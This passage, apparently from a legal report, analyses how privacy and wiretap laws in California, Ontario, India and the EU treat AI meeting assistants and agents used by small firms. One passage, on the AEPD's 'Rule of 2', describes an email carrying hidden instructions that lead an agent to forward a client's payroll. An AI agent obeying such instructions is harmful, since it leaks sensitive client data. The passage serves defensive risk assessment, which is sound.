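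The California rule covers only the services the maker provides to the firm, so the maker could not rely on it to build a separate product that coaches salespeople or to let another customer search the firm's calls. Generative models make this limit harder to apply. The regulation's examples concern email and parcel delivery, where one customer's data do not end up inside the product that the next customer uses. If a model trained on the firm's calls later outputs the bakery owner's bank details to a stranger, the maker would struggle to argue that it used them only internally. To avoid this, a firm can forbid training in its contract, because section 7050 permits this use but gives the maker no right to it.

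A maker that goes beyond these limits, or never signed the required contract, may be a third party. The firm's disclosure of its recordings could then be a sale, which the CCPA defines as an exchange for money or anything else of value. A discount for customers who allow wider use of their calls might count as something of value. The firm would have to tell the people on its calls about the sale and let them opt out, but it would not normally need their permission first. Under the GDPR, it would need a legal basis before it shared anything.

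### A customer's tool or an outside listener

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a wiretapping law from 1967, applies to businesses of any size, including the small practice. Plaintiffs now use it against websites, chatbots and meeting assistants. They can claim $5,000 per violation, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, so a class action over thousands of calls can threaten a company's survival.

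Section 631 of CIPA covers four kinds of conduct: tapping a telephone line, reading or learning the contents of a message in transit without all parties' consent, using information obtained in either way, and helping someone else do any of these. A participant in a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so the software maker's liability depends on whether it counts as part of its customer or as a third party.

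Courts start from two telephone cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man tape-recorded his own call and later played the recording to other people. He had not broken section 631, because the other speaker knew that he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked somebody to listen in secretly while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the former husband had a valid claim against the listener, whom it described as an "unannounced second auditor". A meeting assistant resembles the tape recorder because the practice uses it to record its own call. It also resembles the secret listener, because its maker is a separate company and the bakery's owner may not know that the company is involved.

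Section 631 does not prohibit the maker's involvement if the owner agrees to it. Section 632 also requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential conversation, so the practice needs consent to record one even if the assistant is only its tool.

### What the vendor does and what it could do

The leading decision for vendors is *Graham v. Noom, Inc.*, decided in 2021 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Noom, a weight-loss service, used software from FullStory to record visitors' keystrokes, mouse clicks and scrolling on its website. FullStory kept the recordings on its own servers, where Noom could play them back. Two visitors sued both companies, alleging that the software captured what people typed into Noom's form, including their weight and some medical information, even if they never submitted the form.

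The court dismissed the claims because the visitors had not alleged that FullStory itself used the data, but it allowed them to amend. It treated FullStory as an "extension" of Noom that supplied a tool like the tape recorder in *Rogers*. The court contrasted FullStory with NaviStone, a marketing company that had collected similar data from a shop's website, identified the visitors and added them to its own marketing databases. Since FullStory had done nothing wrong, Noom could not be liable for helping it.

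The test in *Graham* is what the vendor actually does with the data, which is close to how the GDPR separates a processor from a controller. FullStory would have been a processor in the EU for the same reasons.

In 2023, another judge in the same district rejected this approach in *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, which involved similar software. Under *Javier*, a vendor is an outside listener if it can use the data for its own benefit, even if it never does. The best-known case applying this test to AI is *Ambriz v. Google*. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. Callers spoke to a virtual agent, and when a human employee took over, Google's software transcribed the conversation and suggested replies. The plaintiffs said they did not know Google was involved.

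The court dismissed the first complaint, which Misael Ambriz had brought alone over a call to Verizon, but allowed him to amend it (*Ambriz v. Google, LLC*). On 10 February 2025, it let the amended case proceed. Google had argued that it only supplied a tool and could train its models on calls only with its business customers' permission. The court held that the ability to use the calls was enough (Goodwin, 2025), and it inferred that ability from Google's terms of service. According to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*, the terms let Google use call data for its own purposes with a customer's permission, so Google plausibly had the technology to do so.

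So a clause that lets customers control training became evidence against the vendor. Under the GDPR, a processor that could train on its customers' calls but does not is still a processor.

The fullest reasoning for the capability test is in the same court's *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025). Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza. An AI assistant run by ConverseNow answered, thanked her for calling Domino's, and took her name, address and card number. ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's. The judge disagreed and adopted the capability test for two reasons that *Javier* had given. First, Section 631 already has a separate clause about using information, which would add little if nobody could violate the clause on reading messages without also using them. Second, the court in *Ribas* did not consider what the secret listener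 intended to do with what they heard.

The first reason is strong. The second goes further than the capability test, because if a listener's intentions are irrelevant, its abilities should be too. Some courts accept that conclusion and ask only whether the vendor is a separate company. The judge in *Taylor* found that approach less helpful, and it would treat FullStory and almost every other online service as an outside listener. The capability test avoids that result but leaves vendors unsure how to pass it. A promise in the contract may not be enough, since the judge in *Ambriz* looked at what the technology could do. A vendor has a better argument if it discards the audio as soon as it produces the transcript, or if it cannot decrypt what it stores.

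The two tests give different answers only when a vendor could use the calls but does not. ConverseNow would have had trouble under *Graham* as well, because it advertised that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations a month, and its privacy policy listed improving its products and advertisements among its reasons for using the data. A complaint against Salesforce failed at first but succeeded after the plaintiff added details of how the company trained AI models on customers' chats.

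Courts have not settled on either test. On 17 November 2025, a federal court in San Diego allowed a claim to proceed against Invoca, which uses AI to analyse business calls. Holland & Knight (2026) reviewed that case and others and found decisions for both sides but no clear rules.

### From allegations to evidence

In *Ambriz* and *Taylor*, the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Once a court looks at evidence, what a vendor could do counts for less. In July 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for the shoe company Converse in a case about its website's chat feature. As Mayer Brown (2025) explains, the plaintiff's evidence showed at most that the vendor behind the chat could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit. Section 631 treats reading in transit as a separate requirement from the vendor being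 an outsider, and a plaintiff has to prove both. Judge Jay Bybee added that the clause on tapping telephone lines does not apply to internet communications.

Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that this requirement could defeat suits based on a vendor's abilities, because a company that might misuse a call has not yet harmed the caller. It cites *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which the Ninth Circuit applied the requirement strictly to website tracking. At the time, law firms had filed more than a dozen suits over AI call-centre tools since *Ambriz*.

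The prediction came true in *Thele v. Google*, a case about Google's AI model Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs said Google had turned on features that let Gemini analyse private messages. In July 2026 the court dismissed the case because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed, or explained how it had harmed them. They could also switch the features off. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

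They also describe how other plaintiffs have adapted. A woman who called a Chipotle restaurant sued SoundHound, the company behind the AI that answered. She relied only on state law, probably to stay in state court, where the rules on injury can be less strict. She had heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but in her view it did not tell her that another company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes. This matters to the practice because telling the bakery's owner "this call is being transcribed" may not amount to consent to the maker's training.

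The suit over Google's call-centre product is still at an early stage. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing another motion to dismiss their amended claims, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). They argued that Google cannot rely on any consent callers gave under the privacy policies of the companies they called.

### The lawsuit against Otter.ai

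Otter.ai makes a meeting assistant that joins calls as a visible participant. Justin Brewer, who had never had an Otter account, sued the company in August 2025 (*Brewer v. Otter.ai*) after another person's assistant recorded him on a call. He said Otter used such recordings to train its models. The court later combined his suit with three others.

Otter replied that its assistant acts for the person who invites it and so cannot be an outside listener. It also leaves consent to its customers, with an instruction in its terms to "make sure you have the necessary permissions". On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims to proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing machine learning models. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*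 (2026), this allegation was enough for them to argue that Otter was an eavesdropper and not just a service provider for the host.

Otter also failed to get the case dismissed for lack of injury. The plaintiffs in *Thele* could not identify anything that Gemini had read, but here the judge accepted the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations as a plausible injury (MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026)). Claims over the capture of voiceprints under Illinois's biometric data law also survived. The judge dismissed the claims that Otter had hacked into the plaintiffs' computers. According to O'Connell, the judge allowed invasion of privacy claims only from a plaintiff who had been speaking to a medical provider, because it was not enough for the others to call their conversations "sensitive". The plaintiffs may amend most of the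 dismissed claims.

The ruling does not extend to Otter's customers, although O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth managers, tells his readers that it does. No customer is a defendant, and the judge has not decided whether Otter did what the plaintiffs allege. But section 631 also covers anyone who helps an eavesdropper. Noom escaped liability because FullStory was only its tool. If a court finds that a meeting assistant's maker is an outside listener, the practice that invited the assistant can no longer use that defence.

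Otter's assistant appears in the list of participants, but Granola, which plaintiffs sued in the same court in July 2026, does not, because it takes the sound directly from the user's computer. The complaint says that Granola advertises this. Granola can post a notice in the meeting chat, but only if the customer turns that option on. On some subscription plans, it also improves its models with anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out. The other participants have no account through which to opt out.

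The Otter plaintiffs also sued under the federal Wiretap Act, which normally requires only one person on the call to consent. The host's consent would therefore protect Otter unless it intercepted the call in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Judge Lee found it plausible that this exception applied.

A federal court in Illinois had been much more favourable to vendors in January 2026. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* describes a patient's lawsuit against her dental company, Heartland, and RingCentral, whose telephone system used AI to record, transcribe and analyse calls. The court decided the case on another exception in the Wiretap Act, for equipment that a communications company uses in the ordinary course of its business. According to Inside Class Actions, the analysis was part of what RingCentral sold, and refining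 its AI with the calls was "at minimum incidental" to the service. The court thus treated improving a product as part of providing it, an argument much like the one the ICO rejected in the UK.

### A hospital meeting in Ontario

Otter also features in a Canadian case in which the organisation at fault had never chosen to use it. In September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital held a regular online meeting about patients with liver disease. A physician who had left more than a year earlier was still on the calendar invitation, under a personal email address. The physician did not attend, but had recently installed Otter, which joined the meeting anyway. It recorded a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary, with a link to the transcript, to everyone on the invitation, including others who no longer worked at the hospital.

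Under Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act, the hospital is a health information custodian, so it must take reasonable steps to protect patients' information and notify them if anyone uses or discloses it without authority. An agent is a person or company that handles the information for the custodian, within limits the custodian sets. The physician had stopped being the hospital's agent on leaving, and Otter had never been one because the hospital had not hired it.

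The hospital reported the incident to Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner. The Commissioner's office considered the hospital responsible even though the tool was on someone else's device. The hospital had allowed a personal address on the invitation, against its own policy, and had not removed the physician from it. The office closed the case with recommendations instead of an order. It recommended, among other things, that the hospital pursue the deletion of the recording with Otter and keep people in a virtual lobby until the meeting host let them in.

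This result would be much the same under the GDPR, where a controller must also keep unauthorized people out of its meetings. Otter's role is harder to classify, because in the EU a company that keeps a recording for a user who had no right to make it might be a controller or that user's processor. Ontario's commissioner could deal with the hospital's failure without settling Otter's role, since the hospital had to protect patients' information either way.

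Canada's federal law for private companies, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, applies to most commercial handling of personal information in Ontario. It does not define a processor role. An organisation is responsible for the information in its possession or custody, including information it transfers to another company for processing. If the Ontario branch of an accounting firm used a meeting assistant, the firm would be responsible for what the assistant's maker did on its behalf. A maker that used the recordings for its own product would be acting for itself, and would generally need the consent of the people on the calls.

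### Data fiduciaries and processors in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 defines its two main roles, data fiduciary and data processor, much as the GDPR defines controller and processor. Unlike the GDPR, it puts nearly all the duties on the fiduciary, which is responsible for its processor's work whatever their agreement says.

A fiduciary needs a valid contract with any processor it uses to offer goods or services to people. The fiduciary must protect the data with reasonable security, including the data its processor holds. It must also report breaches and make the processor delete data that is no longer needed. The government's November 2025 rules also require the fiduciary to put suitable security terms in the contract. Most of a processor's duties therefore exist only if the fiduciary includes them in the contract.

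Suppose an Indian accounting practice uses the meeting assistant, and the maker leaks the recordings. In the EU, an authority could fine the maker directly for poor security. In India, the Data Protection Board would hold the practice responsible and could fine it up to 2.5 billion rupees for inadequate safeguards. The practice could recover its losses from the maker only if their contract gave it a claim. If a small firm accepts the maker's standard terms, those terms may cap the maker's liability at a few months' subscription fees.

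A maker that decides to train its model on the recordings meets the Act's definition of a fiduciary for the training. This has the same result as Article 28(10) of the GDPR, under which a processor that departs from its instructions in this way becomes a controller, though the Act has no such explicit rule. The maker would have more difficulty justifying the training than in the EU, because the Act allows processing only with consent or for a short list of "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies and certain employment purposes, and has no general equivalent of legitimate interests. One item on the list covers data that people volunteer for a particular purpose. The bakery's owner spoke on the call to discuss her accounts, so this item hardly covers speech recognition research, and the maker would need her consent.

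These duties are not yet in force. The 2025 rules gave companies eighteen months to prepare, until May 2027.

### The meeting assistant's roles compared

Under four of the five laws below, the maker's own use of the recordings can change its role, though the CCPA allows more such use than the others. The Ontario law is the exception because the case there concerned an assistant that the hospital had not authorised.

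| Law | Role names | Event that changes the role | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Controller, processor | The maker trains its general model on the recordings | The maker is a controller for the training and needs its own legal basis |
| CCPA (California) | Business, service provider, third party | The maker goes beyond improving the service it provides, or has no proper contract | The maker may be a third party, and the customer may have to offer an opt-out from a sale |
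| CIPA, section 631 (California) | Party to the conversation (including its tool), outside listener | The maker uses the recordings for itself or, in courts that follow *Javier*, is able to | The maker needs everyone's consent, and people can sue both it and a customer that helped it |
| Personal Health Information Protection Act (Ontario) | Health information custodian, agent | A person or tool without the custodian's authority records patients' information | The hospital remains the custodian and must contain the breach and notify patients |
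| Digital Personal Data Protection Act (India) | Data fiduciary, data processor | The maker decides to use the recordings for its own purpose | The maker becomes a fiduciary with direct duties and will usually need consent |

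## What the rules ask of small organisations

Unlike the California Consumer Privacy Act, the GDPR has no minimum size, so even a bookkeeper who works alone can be a controller. The twelve-person accounting practice usually remains the controller when it adopts an AI feature, even when the software maker sets the terms, because the practice chose the feature, uses it to serve its own clients and can stop using it.

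Size affects how much the practice has to do. Under Article 24, a controller's measures depend on the nature, scope, context and purposes of its processing, and on the risk to people. An agent that moves meetings for 200 clients needs fewer safeguards than one that reads a hospital's patient files. But having no lawyer on staff does not exempt the practice from any duty.

### Before the agent starts work

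An agent can affect almost all of a controller's duties. Before the practice lets one move its client meetings, it has to:

1. Sign a data processing agreement with each processor it hires. Where it already has one, it should check that its instructions cover the agent.
2. Find out which sub-processors each processor uses, and judge whether they will protect the data. If a mistake could seriously harm people, the AEPD wants more than formal documents, such as tests of the agent and a look at incidents that other controllers have reported.
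3. Check whether the agent processes data that nobody processed before. If it only takes over a clerk's work with the same data, the practice needs no new legal basis. If it also reads whole mailboxes, that extra reading needs a legal basis of its own, and an exception under Article 9 if the mail contains health data.
4. Update its privacy notices. People need to know about new recipients, changed storage periods and any new automated decisions. If the data go to an outside AI service, the AEPD expects the practice to tell both the employees who use the agent and the people whose data it handles.
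5. Update its record of processing, which lists what the practice does with personal data and why.
6. Find out where each company processes the data. A transfer outside the EU needs a legal ground and a mention in the notices.
7. Make sure that it can find and delete one person's data in the agent's logs and memory.
8. Reassess the risks, and carry out an impact assessment if they are likely to be high.

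The practice can make most of these tasks easier by giving the agent less data. In the AEPD's example, an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. The practice's agent could likewise check the calendar for free hours without reading what the other appointments are about. The practice could give a human assistant the same instruction, and the AEPD stresses that data minimisation depends on how the controller designs the work, whoever performs it.

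### Requests that reach logs and memory

Suppose the bakery's owner asks the practice for a copy of her data. The practice normally has one month to answer. Before it had an agent, it would have searched its client files and mailbox. Now it must also search the agent's memory, which may contain a note about her dialysis, and the logs of what the agent opened. The AEPD warns that these logs hold information about the employees who use the agent as well as the people in the files, and sometimes about people whose data the agent should never have accessed.

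Employees have rights over this material too. According to the AEPD, a justified access request can cover the prompts a person wrote, so the bookkeeper could ask for hers.

Deletion is more complicated because different copies of the same fact may need different treatment. Tax law may require the practice to keep the bakery's invoices for years, and Article 17 of the GDPR lets it refuse to erase them for that long. Tax law doesn't require an agent to keep a note that a client has dialysis, so if the owner asks, the practice may have to delete the note and keep the accounts. Under Article 19, it must also tell the companies to which it disclosed the erased data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

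The AEPD wants agents to be technically able to handle such requests from the start. A practice of twelve accountants cannot build that capability, but it can ask the maker to demonstrate it before signing. For example, the practice could enter an invented client, let the agent work with it for a day, and then ask the maker to find and delete every trace. If the maker cannot do this, the practice can switch off long-term memory or set a short retention period, both of which the AEPD suggests. The agent will then forget details such as which clients dislike early meetings, but that seems a minor drawback.

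### A new look at risk

According to the AEPD, using an AI agent does not always require a full impact assessment, though many small organisations assume it does. The AEPD accepts that agents are a new technology, but whether Article 35 applies depends on the processing and the kind of agent. An organisation that uses one agent for several kinds of work may need an assessment for some of them and not for others. If it already has an assessment, it should review it.

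The AEPD requires a new round of risk management whenever a controller adds an agent, because the agent changes the nature of the processing. This may show that some risks have fallen. For example, an agent that looks up train times through the practice's own connection might spare an employee the tracking cookies she would have picked up on a travel website.

An agent that moves meetings, with access to one calendar and a few months of correspondence, probably does not need an impact assessment. An agent that reads payroll files with sick leave records for every client is much more likely to need one, because Article 35 always requires an assessment for large-scale processing of health data. National authorities also publish lists of processing that requires an assessment, and the practice should check its country's list before deciding.

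For the security part of the review, the AEPD describes a simple minimum standard called the Rule of 2, which began in 2021 as a rule for web browsers. Under certain conditions, an agent may do any two of the following, but it should never do all three: read material that outsiders could have tampered with, have access to sensitive information, and act without a person's approval.

The practice's agent currently breaks this rule. Anyone can email the practice, the mailbox contains health and wage data, and the agent writes to clients by itself. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to forward the bakery's payroll to another address, and the agent might follow them. The AEPD's example, an agent that answers email automatically, breaks the rule for the same reasons. The practice could keep the agent away from sensitive information, but then it could hardly read the clients' messages.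 Having the bookkeeper approve each message before the agent sends it is easier. This takes her a few seconds per client and gives her a chance to catch the remark about the tax inspection.

The AEPD calls the rule a starting point, because an agent can follow it and still use outdated data or collect too much. The practice should also consider whether the agent makes decisions that significantly affect people, which Article 22 restricts when no human is involved. Moving a meeting is unlikely to count as such a decision, but withholding a baker's wages because her bank details looked suspicious probably would if the agent did it on its own.

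### Counting the work for twelve people

The amount of work depends on the design. Suppose the practice has separate privacy notices for clients, people who appear in clients' files, and its own staff. It organises its record of processing by purpose, and each tool affects two entries. It does not yet have a data processing agreement with the software maker.

The local assistant runs on the practice's computers and keeps no logs. The hosted assistant sends prompts through the maker's servers to a model provider in the United States, and both companies keep logs. The agent comes from the same maker and uses four outside services: the office company's email and calendar, the same model provider, a translation service the practice subscribes to, and a room-booking site. The other companies process the data in the EU.

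| Task | Local assistant | Hosted assistant | Agent with four outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data processing agreements | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Existing agreements to reread | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New processors and sub-processors to check | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Transfers outside the EU to check | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Notices to update | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Record entries to review | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New places to search for a person's data | 0 | 2 | 4 |
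| Risk reviews | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions on whether an impact assessment is necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 18 |

The practice needs only two new agreements, although the agent uses four outside services. One is with the agent's maker, which has its own agreement with the model provider, and the other is with the translation service. The practice already has an agreement with the office company and only has to check that this agreement allows the agent to connect. The booking site is a controller for its bookings, so the practice does not need a data processing agreement with it but should list it as a recipient in its privacy notices. The practice also has four new places to search for personal data, which are the maker's logs, the agent's memory, the model provider's logs and the translation service's logs.

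Most of the extra work comes from moving the data out of the office. The hosted assistant requires nine more tasks than the local one, while the agent requires only five more than the hosted one. These counts understate the agent's work because its risk review has to cover actions as well as answers. If each task took two hours, which is an assumption, the practice would need 8 hours for the local assistant, 26 for the hosted one and 36 for the agent. A full impact assessment would take additional time.

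Some of the work also has to be repeated. If the maker replaces its model provider, the practice has to check the new company, review transfers again and probably correct the notices. The agent has more suppliers that can change, and each may announce changes in a different way.

The count covers only the tools the practice knows about. As the Ontario hospital found, tools an organisation never chose can reach the same data. The practice could start by asking its employees which assistants they already use, without threatening anyone who answers honestly. Otherwise, it may complete all 13 tasks for the approved assistant while a trainee pastes the same payroll into another.

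The EU's published estimates of compliance costs are of little use to a firm of this size. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) reports that the European Commission expects a current relief package for larger companies to save 380 million euros a year. The Commission originally expected almost 38,000 companies to fall into the new category that benefits, which would mean about 10,000 euros each. But the package also covers capital markets, trade defence and batteries, so the figure does not show what anyone would save on data protection. The companies in the new category are also far larger than the accounting practice.

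### The record-keeping exemption

Article 30 requires controllers and processors to keep a record of their processing. A controller's record includes the purposes of the processing, the kinds of data and people involved, the recipients, any transfers abroad, and where possible the deletion periods and security measures. Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees, and many small firms believe this means they don't need to keep a record.

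Small organisations are rarely exempt from keeping records of how they process personal data. They must still record processing that is likely to pose a risk to people, is more than occasional, or includes sensitive data such as health data or data about criminal convictions. A practice that runs payrolls every month, for example, processes personal data regularly, and the sick leave in those payrolls is health data. Almost any organisation that pays staff or keeps customer accounts processes personal data more than occasionally.

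The EU is about to widen this exemption through a package called Omnibus IV. Under the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), an organisation with fewer than 1,000 people would have to record only two kinds of activity. The first is any activity likely to result in a high risk within the meaning of Article 35. The second is any core activity for which the GDPR requires a data protection officer because the organisation monitors people, or handles sensitive data, on a large scale. The exemption would not cover public authorities.

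A firm of twelve people was already below the old limit, so it would benefit from the narrower exceptions, not the higher limit. News reports, including Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé* (2026), have concentrated on the limit. Under the narrower exceptions, the risk would have to be high to trigger the record-keeping duty, and the exception for processing that is more than occasional would disappear. Sensitive data would no longer trigger the duty automatically. According to the recitals, processing such data to meet obligations under employment and social security law does not always create a high risk.

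The rules could apply differently to the bakery and the practice, even for the same payroll. For the bakery, paying wages is ancillary to selling bread, so it could probably stop keeping a record of it. For the practice, payroll is one of the services it sells and therefore probably a core activity, so it would have to check whether it handles health data on a large scale. The files of 200 small businesses may well not count as large scale, but the GDPR sets no numerical threshold. A software maker that relays payrolls for thousands of practices is much more likely to need a record.

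None of this was in force in early December 2026. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the text on 3 June, and the member states' representatives confirmed it on 26 June. Parliament adopted the package in late November, according to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026), but the Council still had to adopt it formally. The new rule will take effect on the twentieth day after publication, and the practice still needs its record until then.

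Even then, the change would remove at most two tasks from the practice's count, leaving 11 for the hosted assistant and 16 for the agent. Omnibus IV's other amendments to the GDPR only change definitions and require mid-sized companies' needs to be considered in codes of conduct and certification. None of the amendments changes the rules on notices, data processing agreements or people's rights.

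AK Europa, which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected to the proposal because keeping a record helps companies understand their own processing, including how to use AI safely. For example, to decide that its agent does not need a record, the practice has to judge the risk, which requires knowing which data go to which company and how long they stay there. Once it has written that down, it has most of a record. The exemption is more useful for routine work that never changes, such as the practice's own holiday calendar.

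### Proposals on personal data and AI training

A separate and more disputed package, the Digital Omnibus, could change more of the GDPR. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission proposed it in November 2025 and presented it as a way to save 5 billion euros by 2029. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

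The member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to change. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they would instead add rules on pseudonymisation. If the member states get their way, a maker that replaces names with codes will still have to argue from the EDPS v SRB judgment that it does not hold personal data, and the practice should not rely on that argument when buying a product.

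The position would also make it easier to train AI models on personal data. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans that creates "massive loopholes". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also expects a weaker law. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose government led the talks, said the agreement would maintain "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Business groups have the opposite complaint. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, by Sweden's main employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, accuses the member states of retreating from simplification.

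Rules that made it easier to train AI on personal data would affect the practice mainly through its software maker. With a firmer legal basis for training, the maker would have less reason to ask its customers first, so more contracts might allow training by default. The practice would still need its own legal basis for handing over the bakery's payroll, so it should look for a contract that prohibits training.

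The Digital Omnibus is much further from becoming law than Omnibus IV. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. A small organisation choosing an assistant now should plan for the current GDPR.

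### Help for organisations without a lawyer

Some regulators offer direct advice. IMY advised Eggsplain through an "express sandbox", a free service that it tried out in the spring of 2026, mainly for small and medium-sized organisations. The service is a simpler version of IMY's longer innovation sandbox. Specialists in law, AI and security gave the guidance orally, and IMY published the conclusions so that others could use them.

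A sandbox cannot advise every small firm in Sweden, and Eggsplain, as a supplier, has different questions from the accountants who might buy from it. But a customer can use the published report to check its own supplier's claims. If a supplier says it is a processor for everything it does but also fine-tunes a model for all its customers, the customer can point to IMY's scenarios and ask for an explanation.

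Templates save more time for most organisations. The AEPD recommends its own tool, Gestiona, for keeping the record, making an inventory and assessing risk. The European Commission has published standard clauses for agreements between controllers and processors, which are useful when a small maker has no proper agreement of its own. A large maker will usually insist on its own contract, but the practice can check it against the Commission's clauses to see what is missing.

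The practice can also save work by recording its AI uses by task instead of by product. It might have one entry for drafting letters, one for answering questions from client files and one for moving appointments. Each entry would state which data the tool may access, which companies receive that data, how long they keep it and who approves the result. If the practice replaces one drafting tool with another, it only has to change the list of companies and check that the rest of the entry is still correct.

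The types of processing in the record should separate tools that produce text from tools that act. A single entry for "client correspondence" should not cover both an assistant that drafts letters and an agent that sends them, because only the agent can send payroll data to the wrong person before anyone has checked the letter. The GDPR sets a minimum for what a record must contain but no maximum, so the practice can add a line about approval to its existing record. The AEPD also encourages organisations to combine the record with their list of quality-control processes.

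The AEPD also suggests using agents to monitor suppliers' contracts and terms of service. The practice could give an agent the public terms and sub-processor lists of its five suppliers and have it report changes every week. This would be a sensible first job for an agent, because the documents contain little personal data and the agent would not need access to the mailbox. Such reports might have helped some customers when Microsoft made a series of changes to Copilot. Somebody at the practice would still have to read the report and decide whether to object.

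### Whether software makers should do more of this

Small organisations repeat much of this work unnecessarily. Of the 13 tasks for the hosted assistant, six concern facts that are the same for every customer: the agreement with the maker, the checks on the maker and the model provider, the transfer to the United States, and how to find a person's data in two sets of logs. If the maker had 3,000 customers and each spent two hours on each of these six tasks, together they would spend 36,000 hours on questions the maker could answer once. Most would also answer less accurately than the maker, because they cannot inspect its servers.

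The maker also writes the contract and chooses the model provider. A practice can refuse terms it dislikes, but it is hard to leave a program that holds ten years of clients' books. To correct a fault in the assistant, a regulator would have to pursue 3,000 small controllers or persuade one maker, and the Irish talks over private messages suggest that persuading the maker is faster. The EU AI Act already places duties on the company that supplies an AI system.

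The first argument against making the maker responsible is that it lacks information it would need for the other seven tasks. It does not know what the practice has told the bakers, which purposes are in the practice's record, or whether the practice needs sick leave records to answer a question about wages. It cannot judge the risk of an agent without knowing whose mail the agent will read. If the law made the maker responsible for those judgments, it would have to monitor how its customers use the product, and it would learn more about the bakery's staff than it does now. A practice with no duties of its own would also have less reason to choose a careful maker over a cheaper one, or to stop an employee from giving an agent access to every mailbox in the office.

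Assigning each duty to whoever has the information would be better for small organisations, much as Reed and colleagues propose for agents. For the bookkeeping assistant, the maker could have a direct legal duty to publish which companies receive the prompts, where they process them, how long they keep them and how a customer can delete them. The practice would still decide whether to use the assistant, for which clients and with which data. Sharing every duty through joint control would not help much, because a small practice has little power to negotiate the split.

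Processors already have to provide much of this information under Article 28, but they owe the duty to show compliance under a contract that the maker drafted, and a customer who gets a vague answer has to press for a better one alone. With a direct duty to publish, an authority could act on one complaint and have the information corrected for all 3,000 customers. The duty could also cover makers that have no role under privacy law today, such as the supplier of a local assistant whose next update might start sending crash reports. Very small makers might struggle to afford this, but a company should be able to say where its customers' prompts go before it sends them.

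Existing law already allows part of this. Under Article 28(5), a processor can use an approved code of conduct or certification as evidence that it offers sufficient guarantees. A maker could have its assistant certified once, and each practice could rely on the certificate for much of its checking, as long as it covers the AI feature and the companies behind it. A certificate issued before the update that added the assistant would be of little use.
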